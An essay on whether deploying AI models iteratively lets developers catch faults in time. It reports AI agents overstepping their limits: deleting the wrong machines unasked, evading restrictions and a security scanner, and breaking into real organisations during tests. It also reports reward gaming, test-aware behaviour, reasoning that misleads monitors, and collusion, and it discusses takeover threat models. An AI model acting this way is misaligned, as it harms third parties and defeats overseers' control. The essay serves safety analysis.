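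Metagaming can increase without anyone training for it. When OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve the abilities of an earlier model, o3, the model's explicit recognition of alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of the training included no such tests. In one test, which tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming later fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and falsification from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had become more honest or had stopped writing such thoughts down.

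They also warned that iterative deployment itself may select for models that behave well only when they expect to be watched. This could happen when a company catches misbehaviour in use, turns it into a test and trains the model until it passes. Tests made from ordinary conversations reduce this risk because they give the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

### Coding agents and pretend tools

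Simulation is much harder when the model acts on a computer. A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, reading files, running programs and contacting other services, and each result depends on the state of those systems at the time. Recreating all of those systems exactly is often impractical, and running an unreleased model on the real ones could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

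OpenAI's solution is to have another model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to GPT-5.4. They gave the simulating model the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge then saw a real and a simulated version of the same task and had to pick the real one. Without these resources, the judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

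That result probably makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the team had spent eight rounds improving the simulator against this kind of judge. In later tests with newer models, the simulated version won about 42% of the time.

The method made a useful forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the simulation, OpenAI found that severe misbehaviour was more common than with GPT-5.5, and it saw a similar increase when its staff used the model. Severe misbehaviour here means actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Some of the simulated tasks came from staff use of a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not based only on the old model's conversations. In one real case, someone asked the agent to delete three virtual machines. It could not find them, so it chose three others and ran the clean-up on those without asking. OpenAI released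 the model anyway, noting that such behaviour was still rare and advising users to supervise long coding tasks.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, the next generation, received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated tasks, 53% fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more common. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. These simulations were evidently less convincing than the ones built from chats, although the 0.76% is hard to compare because the original work used a mix of models.

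OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested explained Astra's better score by removing every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags than the other model. This makes the improvement more credible, but the check can't detect awareness that a model doesn't write down.

### Checks by outsiders

Outside researchers can run the same kind of simulation on the public conversations in WildChat, with somewhat less accurate results.

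In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models answer about 100,000 public WildChat conversations and compared the results with real use. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, even though people had written the conversations at least 18 months before that model existed. But 95% of the estimates fell within a factor of about 11 of the true rate, so an outsider could use them to tell a common fault from a very rare one, but not to detect a 40% increase.

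Outsiders usually cannot read a model's raw reasoning either. Withholding it from the grader raised the average error in misalignment estimates from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, a surprisingly small increase. The error grew more for some faults. For example, estimates of how often a model conceals its uncertainty became about three times worse, as one might expect, since the evidence for that uncertainty is in the reasoning.

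The method did worst on the six faults most connected with tools and long tasks, where its errors were about 37 times as large as for the other faults. WildChat has few conversations that involve tools or long tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies, using GPT-5.4 to judge their answers to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents conversations to draw out serious misalignment, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. The researchers did not know whether this was because ordinary chats reveal something about how a model behaves when more is at stake, or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary failings, such as making things up. They acknowledged that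 an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model.

The public data weakens one argument for releasing new models quickly. A developer needs real conversations to run a simulation, but it could collect them from an older model in public use and test several unreleased models on them, learning a good deal about each before release. Recent conversations give better forecasts, so the developer would still benefit from keeping a fairly current model in use.

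### What old conversations leave out

People ask a model for things they think it can do. If a new model can run a small business by itself, very few conversations with its predecessor will ask for this, so the simulation will hardly test that ability. The four models in the study were close relatives, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the results would hold after a large jump in capability. The forecasts are therefore likely to be least reliable for the releases that worry people most.

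People's habits change even without a new model. The rate of a typical fault varied more from week to week while one model was in use than it did between that model and the next. OpenAI also edited system prompts during those weeks, so users were not the only cause. Either way, a developer could easily mistake a change in the conversations for a change in the model.

The simulation also generates only one reply, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones, so it can miss faults that build up over a conversation. Bing's chatbot became hostile partly because its own strange replies became part of the conversation. A new model with the same tendency would receive a transcript of its predecessor's calm answers and might continue in the same tone. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the team's estimates of overall rates, but a fault confined to very long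 conversations would barely affect those rates.

This method misses failures too rare to appear in a limited sample of conversations. OpenAI puts the detection limit in its experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages, and still recommends deliberately attacking the model to look for catastrophic failures.

Graders need to know which behaviors to count as faults. The study's 20 categories include encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusions but not sycophancy, even though flattery was common after the GPT-4o update of April 2025. A simulation of that update would almost certainly have produced plenty of flattery, but graders would have counted it only if someone had decided it was a fault.

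Many of the graders also depend on readable reasoning. For example, a made-up fact counts as a deception only if the model's reasoning shows that the model treated it as untrue. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and has more control over what it writes there. If that trend continues, the measured rate of a fault could fall from one model to the next while the real rate stays the same. Running the same graders on real conversations after release would not expose the error, because they would miss the same faults.

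## Whether lessons arrive before the next training run

Complaints, ratings, tests made from old conversations and other lessons from use help only if the developer still has time to act on them. By the time people report a fault in one model, its developer may already have chosen the training text and reward signals for the next.

### The timing condition

Suppose a developer releases model A on day 0 and settles the relevant part of model B's training on day F. The developer needs D days to notice a fault in model A, E days to explain it and R days to prepare a repair, such as corrected example answers. The lesson arrives in time for model B only if D + E + R ≤ F.

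Each stage of building a model has its own deadline. Developers settle most of the pretraining text first, then the example answers and reward signals for post-training, then the launch tests. They can still edit the system prompt after launch. A lesson that comes too late for pretraining may therefore still reach the next model through post-training or the system prompt, but with a less deep effect on the model.

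Suppose a fault takes 20 days to notice, 30 to explain and 25 to repair, or 75 days in all. If pretraining of model B starts on day 60 and post-training on day 120, the lesson arrives too late for pretraining but in time for post-training.

Now suppose AI helps the company develop models twice as fast, so that the deadlines fall on days 30 and 60. Suppose it also halves the time needed for explanation and repair, while people still take as long as before to come to harm and realise it. The lesson then takes 47.5 days and still reaches post-training. A slower harm, such as users' growing dependence on a chatbot, might take 50 days to notice. At the old pace, that lesson took 105 days and reached post-training. At the new pace, it takes 77.5 days and arrives more than two weeks late.

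### From GPT-4 to the releases of 2026

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT opened to the public on November 30, so reports from ChatGPT's users came too late for GPT-4's pretraining. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, which left 104 days to use those reports in post-training and tests.

OpenAI could apply lessons from GPT-3 to GPT-4's pretraining because customers had been using GPT-3 since June 2020. When a company is already training its next model while it prepares to release the current one, lessons from that release about the pretraining text often have to wait until the model after next. GPT-5.5 had a similar problem because it started training before OpenAI had traced its models' frequent mentions of goblins to a reward signal.

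Companies have since shortened the intervals between releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.6 in July, and published safety results for GPT-6 Astra in September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 two months later. Some of these models may share a pretrained base, in which case developers would only have to apply a lesson in post-training. But two months is less time than OpenAI had between releasing ChatGPT and GPT-4.

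The pace of AI development may well increase. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

When a model helps build its successor, its faults need to be caught earlier, because its influence starts when the company's researchers begin to use it, which may be weeks before the public does. If model A tends to cheat on tests and the company has it write training tasks for model B, some of those tasks may reward cheating. Model B could then pick up the fault even if the developer didn't train it on any of model A's answers.

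### Catching a fault during training

Developers have the most time to act if they catch a fault before training ends. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that did not mention one. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company went back to a version from three days earlier, changed the training tasks and resumed training. A year earlier, it had detected Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat only late in training.

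By spring, Anthropic was making training environments, which combine tasks with automatic scoring, faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide on each one, and flawed environments accumulated faster than staff could fix or remove them. Anthropic also found that it had accidentally based some rewards on models' written reasoning, which might teach the models to hide what they were thinking.

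In April, the company stopped all changes to its environments for about a month. It rebuilt its review process and flagged over 10% of the environments it was using. It restored the flagged environments only after staff had fixed them. Some flaws still got through, partly because reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings as false alarms.

To find out what such flaws could cause, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tampered with its own reward and tended to break out of its sandbox, an isolated space meant to keep a program from reaching other systems. In a later test based loosely on the Hugging Face break-in, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs. Anthropic tested eight of its ordinary models on the same scenario, and none carried out the attack.

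This is good evidence that finding bad environments before training is worth a month's delay. It probably overstates the danger from a few bad environments, because Anthropic picked all 80 for their flaws, and flawed environments would be a minority in an ordinary training run.

### OpenAI's long-running model

If a fault survives training, a company's own staff may find it before the public does. The fullest published example is a model that OpenAI described in July 2026. OpenAI designed it to work alone for very long periods, and it had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. A limited number of employees used it under monitoring.

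Earlier models had generally stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. The new one often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI told it to post its results only to the company's internal Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions, and published the results.

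Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record entries cited the work, including one that Claude Opus 4.7 submitted when another company tested it on the same benchmark.

In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to obtain them. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised its next one and told the user that it was getting around the scanner. OpenAI's existing controls mostly checked one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence was not.

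OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It found that models forgot instructions during long tasks, and that training this model to remember them improved its behavior. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user has checked what is happening, and gave users better tools for seeing what the model had done.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged all those they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model had no good reason to explore other machines assigned to its own user but did so anyway, and it tried and failed to get into some belonging to other employees. In another, which seems more serious than "low severity" suggests, it issued a command that would have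 stopped every program it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

OpenAI concluded that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment. The experience is stronger evidence for giving a few employees access first, since OpenAI found these faults without any public use of the model. OpenAI has not said how long the pause lasted, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company could repeat the process every two months.

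Two events that month cast doubt on how far the lessons had spread. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, although severe misbehaviour in coding tasks was more common than with GPT-5.5. The lessons may have come too late for that model's training, or may not have been enough. On July 21, the day after publishing its account, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a closed cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face. The safeguards OpenAI had improved were for staff use, whereas the break-in happened during a test.

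### Break-ins during tests

OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity by its models, and Hugging Face's team separately detected and stopped the intrusion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Anthropic took far longer to find similar incidents of its own.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23 and found three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

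In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

All four happened in cybersecurity tests of the kind Anthropic regularly ran before releasing a model. An outside partner had built the tests. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. The models were running without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's public products.

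Opus 4.7 broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used what it obtained to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real. Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

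The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case in August. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

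In all these cases, the developers were trying to learn about a model safely, but the test caused the damage. A company therefore cannot assume that postponing release will give it time to make mistakes in private.

#### What seven unnoticed months cost

Anthropic found the January incident after it had released the finished Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 5, among other models, so it could not use the incident to improve any of them. The incident might have mattered most for Mythos 5, whose behaviour concerned Anthropic most.

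Anthropic had trained two versions of that model. The training for one included some early exercises in respecting limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The training for the other left them out and discouraged unnecessary questions. In tests, this second version behaved slightly worse, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. OpenAI had made a similar choice with GPT-4o in April 2025.

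Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and continued training it with a wider set of exercises. It then scored how much the model twisted evidence to justify its actions, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The model trained with the extra exercises averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

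Anthropic chose between the two versions of Mythos 5 after the January incident, since it had compared both with Mythos Preview, which was still in training in February. If anyone had read the record of that incident by the time of the choice, Anthropic could have weighed a real break-in against its employees' preference. That might not have changed the decision, but the break-in would have been much better evidence than a small difference in test scores.

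#### A quick explanation that was partly wrong

In its first account, on July 30, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and the company took this largely at face value. Within six weeks, Anthropic instead thought that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

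The company reached the new conclusion by rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real led Mythos 5 to acknowledge more often that it might cause harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped.

The two explanations call for different fixes. If the misconfigured test had been the only problem, Anthropic could have closed the connection and left its training unchanged. A company with a deadline two weeks away might have done that.

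Mythos 5's written reasoning could also mislead automated monitors. When Anthropic used one to review the incident afterwards, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. Newer blocking monitors, built after the incidents, reliably caught the behaviour.

#### Improvement without a lesson

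Later models behaved better. In a recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In tests that tempted models to leave their sandbox, the rate fell from 59% for Mythos 5 to 15% for Opus 5 and zero for Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic attributes the decline in biased reasoning to training changes made independently of the incidents, and it had not been tracking such reasoning closely until it investigated them. Opus 5 came out in July, the same month the company found the first three incidents, so their lessons could hardly have shaped its training. Anthropic has built the lessons into new release tests, including a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution, and later models will show whether those tests help.

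### What companies lose by keeping models internal

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, November 24) that both companies have models far more powerful than those they have released. An Anthropic mathematician used one of the unreleased models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. According to more than two dozen sources, many employees no longer believe such models can be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought companies should stop training new ones.

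If companies do keep their best models internal, far fewer people will use them. Suppose 5,000 employees each hold 20 conversations a day with a new model. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations would appear about once every 100 days, compared with ten times a day on a public service with 100 million daily conversations.

Automated internal work can partly substitute for public use. Anthropic's 481 million records came from tests, training and other internal runs, which could well reveal a fault in how a model handles files or passwords. But those runs would include very few conversations with lonely teenagers, and employees are unlikely to ask a model at work whether to stop taking their medication.

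Outsiders would also see less. Users and journalists exposed the Bing chatbot's hostility and GPT-4o's flattery, but they cannot find problems in a model they have never used. Embedded evaluators can partly replace them. Anthropic has given METR's staff access similar to an employee's, so they can examine internal models and safety practices. These evaluators can investigate more deeply than a journalist, but a few of them cannot try everything that millions of users would.

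The gap also makes lessons from the public model less useful. If the company's best internal model is two generations ahead and helps build the next one, users are reporting faults in a system that the company's researchers have largely stopped working on. Even if the company collected more feedback than ever, replaying those users' conversations on the internal model would reveal little about its new abilities.

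Developers have to weigh these losses against the harm that release could do. Mills reports that the strongest models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. If that is right, a wide release would be a reckless way to study them. Developers could instead sell products for science, mathematics or business that use a model without opening it to everyone. Users would then find faults in those products, but few in the model's general behaviour.

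Keeping a model internal does not remove the danger either, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes the claim that catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour is unlikely in external use "compared with internal usage". This makes sense because a company's own agents may have access to its code, its training systems and the next model. Anthropic therefore reviews models before internal deployment as well as before release.

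### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that companies should slow down so that risk prevention could keep up. He made this argument in September, the same month as OpenAI's Pachocki.

On November 30, Amodei (2026) made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for laws based on five principles and described steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. One principle is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei wrote that AI could not yet do this but might be able to soon.

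Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main purpose was to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Reuters adds that the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

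This delay gives lessons more time to arrive before the next training run. Suppose a model came out on September 20 and a lesson from it took 75 days to learn. The lesson would be ready on December 4, too late for a pretraining run that started in November but in time for one that started in January.

How much Anthropic gave up is less clear. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but the company could continue its other research. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that Anthropic really did give something up by moving researchers to safety work.

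Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei described this as a small first step and said the period might grow. The same essay proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days at first and let a government agency extend this substantially. The Straits Times attributes the shorter commitment to competition and pressure from investors. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month.

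In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Eli Lifland of the forecasting group AI Futures Project used a model of AI progress to estimate how much time these measures would gain. The estimates are medians, with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
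| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Lifland assumed that the waits would continue throughout the acceleration. He also assumed that the longer wait would apply to every small improvement in a model, an assumption he called generous. By contrast, he estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this estimate slightly too low. That delay affects one training run while research continues, whereas a waiting period recurs with each new model.

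The mathematician Olle Häggström thought the 14-day offer was far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off, which would make the waits total 84 days. The real delay would probably be shorter, since researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

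### Would 14 days have been enough?

Anthropic's two-week waiting period, during which a new model cannot shape its successor, is meant to slow self-improvement. The company has not promised to repair every fault in that time, but it can also use the two weeks to find out what is wrong with the model. The known cases give some idea of how much a company could find in two weeks.

| Case | How long the developer took to recognise the problem |
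|---|---|
| Mythos Preview gaming its rewards | At most a few days, during training |
| GPT-4o's flattery | About three days after release |
| Bing's hostile replies | A week after launch, but 12 weeks after a complaint from India |
| Goblins in ChatGPT | Months, to find the cause |
| Harm to ChatGPT users in distress | Months |
| Earliest of the first three Anthropic break-ins | About three months |
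| Break-in by an early Opus 4.6 | About seven months |

Two weeks would have been enough to notice GPT-4o's flattery and Bing's hostility, provided that people were using the models in ways that revealed these faults. A few thousand employees might not have used them that way. If staff held 100,000 conversations a day, they would hold 1.4 million in two weeks. That would give them about a 75% chance of encountering a fault that occurs once in a million conversations, but only about a 13% chance of encountering one that occurs once in 10 million, and someone would still have to recognise it as a fault.

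Anthropic had the evidence of the break-ins for months before it searched, and then found the first three incidents in one day. A thorough search during a two-week wait would have been more useful than seven months without one. A waiting period therefore improves safety more if the company checks all of a new model's activity during it, which Anthropic's newer monitoring is partly designed to do.

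The 14-day wait would not have prevented the break-ins, because they happened in tests, and a company that has just finished training a model will test it heavily during that time. Preventing them required a properly closed sandbox.

Fourteen days would also have been too short for most of the explanations and repairs. Anthropic took about six weeks to correct its first account of the incidents. Its review of training environments took a month, and it paused some of the riskier ones for several weeks after the break-ins. The 60 to 90 days Amodei proposed for the law fit these times much better. When a developer finds a serious fault on day ten, the 14-day limit helps only if the developer is willing to keep the model out of its research until it has dealt with the fault.

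## Failures that release may not reveal in time

A developer that studies a new model for 90 days will usually find more faults than one that studies it for 14. But extra time helps only if people can see the faults and can still repair them. The best-known objection to iterative deployment is that a very capable AI system could fail in ways that people can't see and can no longer repair.

OpenAI heard this objection before it published its 2023 plan. Altman had sent a draft to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. The draft proposed deploying weaker systems to "avoid" a scenario with only one shot to get things right. Soares replied that this would not help with the one-shot problems he expected, as he recounted in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* (2023). OpenAI changed "avoid"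 to "minimize" in the published plan. Soares thought Altman had reworded some sentences to allow for more views without engaging much with the arguments.

The argument runs as follows:

1. People learn from a failure only if they notice it and can still act afterwards.
2. A sufficiently capable AI system might have faults that nobody notices, or do harm that nobody can reverse.
3. So there will be a first critical try, the first occasion on which people could not recover from an AI system's failure.
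4. Until then, developers can test their safety methods only on systems whose failures people survive.

If all four steps are right, developers will depend at the crucial moment on methods that nobody has tested under the conditions that matter.

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) explains why safety researchers should concentrate on this possibility. If people can see what is wrong with AI and keep correcting it, they will probably survive, so most scenarios in which AI kills everyone are ones where this process breaks down. That is a good reason to study how the process could break down, but it isn't evidence that the process will.

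### Faults that nobody sees

Wentworth's simplest example is a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The easiest way to do this is to stop the program from reporting errors, so it fails silently. Customers have as many problems as before, and later probably more, while the executive sees steady progress.

Wentworth thinks that training a model on human feedback has the same effect. It rewards answers that look good to people, so it removes the faults they notice and favours the ones they overlook. A model can improve a lot while becoming harder to check. Suppose it has 100 faults and human graders can see 80 of them. Training removes 60 of those 80, turns 18 into versions that the graders miss, and leaves 2 as they were. The model now has 40 faults, but the graders can see only 2 of them.

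Anthropic's work on test-gaming may contain slight evidence that training can make a fault harder to recognise. On the same coding problems, Sonnet 4 cheated 91% less often than Sonnet 3.7 according to a classifier, but only 48% less according to hidden tests. The gap could mean that Sonnet 4 had learned to cheat less recognisably, but it could also come from honest solutions that failed the hidden tests, so the figures are only suggestive. In GPT-4o, by contrast, training on users' ratings made flattery so blatant that people noticed it within days.

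Organisations hide problems all the time, and Wentworth argues that these problems often come to light only after a disaster. In Wentworth's view, humanity has survived this because disasters with 20th-century technology were rarely capable of killing everyone.

Some faults stay hidden because they take so long to do harm. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but slowly damaged people's brains. A test would have had to run for decades on a large population to reveal the damage, and public use of the petrol in effect served as that test. OpenAI took months to recognise how ChatGPT affected people in distress. A subtler effect on how millions of people reason could take much longer to find, and by then several more generations of models might have the same effect.

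### Harm that nobody can reverse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, made the first critical try central to this debate. Joe Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) quotes him as accepting that researchers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. But he argues that once they run a system powerful enough to kill everyone, they cannot learn from a sufficiently bad mistake because nobody will survive it.

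Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought that people were conflating several ideas. The lack of a second chance matters only if failure is reasonably likely. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try in a sense, since anyone who swallows a deadly poison can't learn from the mistake, but it isn't frightening because almost no bottles contain poison.

People also sometimes get very difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in situations that are less dangerous but similar enough to teach them what they need. Carlsmith thinks the core of the worry is that this kind of practice will not be possible with AI. That claim does not follow from the fact that some failures are final.

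He defines the critical point as the first time AI has a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tries. He distinguishes four ways this could happen.

| Who could take over | What it would require | How hard it is to avoid, according to Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| One AI agent alone | That agent tries | Avoidable, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each agent |
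| Several agents that can coordinate | All of them try, together | Harder, because people will probably rely on AI agents to restrain other agents |
| Several agents acting separately within a short time | They all seek power at about the same time | Harder still, because blocking communication between them does not prevent it |
| Several agents acting separately over a long time | They all seek power at some point in the period | Easier than over a short time, because people can correct each case |

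Developers might therefore never build a system that could take over by itself. But if they use AI agents to guard against other AI agents, their safety depends on the guards not joining a takeover attempt. The OpenAI agents that used a forbidden bulletin board to help each other cheat on a test were very far from taking over the world, but they showed that developers cannot assume agents will act separately.

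Carlsmith adds that developers may not know when they have reached the critical point. The probability that a takeover attempt would succeed could rise gradually from one system to the next.

### The case for learning from weaker systems

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepted much of this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, and he thought there was a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup. But he rejected the idea that researchers could learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand, and he accused Yudkowsky of often conflating that idea with the need to get the first critical try right.

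Yudkowsky argued that many problems would not appear in advance, partly because a model able to deceive its makers could hide its other faults. Christiano answered that researchers can study deception itself in weaker systems. Solving it would let them see the other faults and work on them, and if they fail to solve it, the other faults hardly matter.

He also doubted that a model could keep its abilities secret for long. Training constantly adjusts a model towards impressive results, which works against any tendency to hold back. People should therefore see slightly less impressive feats before a dangerous one. This is more reassuring about a model's abilities than about its intentions, because a model could do its best on every task and still conceal what it would do if nobody could stop it.

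Christiano's reply is a stronger argument for experiments than for public release, since researchers could do much of this work without selling anything. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* similarly proposes that developers who cannot guarantee a safe model should concentrate on catching and correcting an unsafe one. This plan depends on developers noticing when a model is unsafe, so Wentworth's objection applies to it directly.

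Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, gives a fuller defence of learning from real use in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), speaking only for himself. He assumes that future systems will largely be scaled-up versions of current ones, which would make lessons from current models relevant to stronger ones. He acknowledges the uncomfortable implication that a safety method that shows no sign of working now will probably not work later either.

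Later that year, Barak responded to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. He expected AI's failures to grow along with its abilities, so that developers who missed a dangerous tendency in the lab would see it in the real world well before it could kill everyone. If disaster still happened, he wrote, it would be because people "had many shots and missed them all".

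Events since then fit this prediction fairly well. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were much more serious than anything the Bing chatbot did, and people could still recover from them. But Anthropic took about seven months to find one of them, so a detectable failure can still go unnoticed for months. The break-ins also don't rule out a sudden catastrophe later, since small failures could come first whether or not one follows.

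The best support for this side is how badly people plan without experience. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes Epic's hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That information was in the records used for testing, but it would not be available in time for a real prediction. The essay notes that testers also missed the Bing chatbot's hostility, which seems obvious in hindsight.

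Commercial aviation became much safer through experience, but the improvement was slow. Barak puts its current record at about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. He notes that deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of about 100, which at a steady pace is a factor of about 2.5 per decade. Airlines could learn this slowly because no crash was large enough to stop people from investigating it, but Barak writes that AI developers do not have 50 years.

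Yudkowsky and Soares agree that new designs rarely work the first time. But they argue that if planning without experience usually fails, and nobody can get experience of the case that matters, companies should not build the system. The poor record of planning is a good reason not to rely on theory alone, but it does not show that practice on weak systems will be enough.

Christiano also conceded to the critics that companies can probably make valuable AI products without solving alignment. People usually solve technical problems because their products fail until they do, but commercial failure may not force companies to solve alignment until it is too late. GPT-4o's flattery is a small example, since users in the trial liked it.

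### Small steps and sudden changes

Barak describes progress as a series of models, M₁, M₂ and so on, each somewhat more capable than the last. In his account, developers only have to use what they learned from the first n models to make model n + 1 safe, rather than reason from M₁ all the way to a superintelligence.

He cites METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can do was roughly quadrupling every year. At that rate, a company that releases a model every three months increases the length of tasks its models can do by about 41% with each release, while a company that releases once a year quadruples it. More frequent releases make the steps smaller but leave less time to learn from each one.

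Yudkowsky replied under Barak's post that gradual progress does not remove the difference between a failure that people can study and one that kills them. Barak doubted that an alignment method would work one day and fail completely after one more short training run. Yudkowsky's point does not require that, because even a model that changes little from day to day could suddenly behave differently.

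One commenter illustrated this with an AI whose chance of taking over the world rises by one percentage point a day. The AI tries only when it thinks its chance has reached 23%, so it behaves well for 22 days and its developers have nothing to repair. If they could trick it into overestimating its chance by five points, it would try on day 18, when its real chance was 18%. They would probably survive and learn something, though at an appalling risk. If the AI were waiting for 99%, the same trick would make it try when its real chance was 94%.

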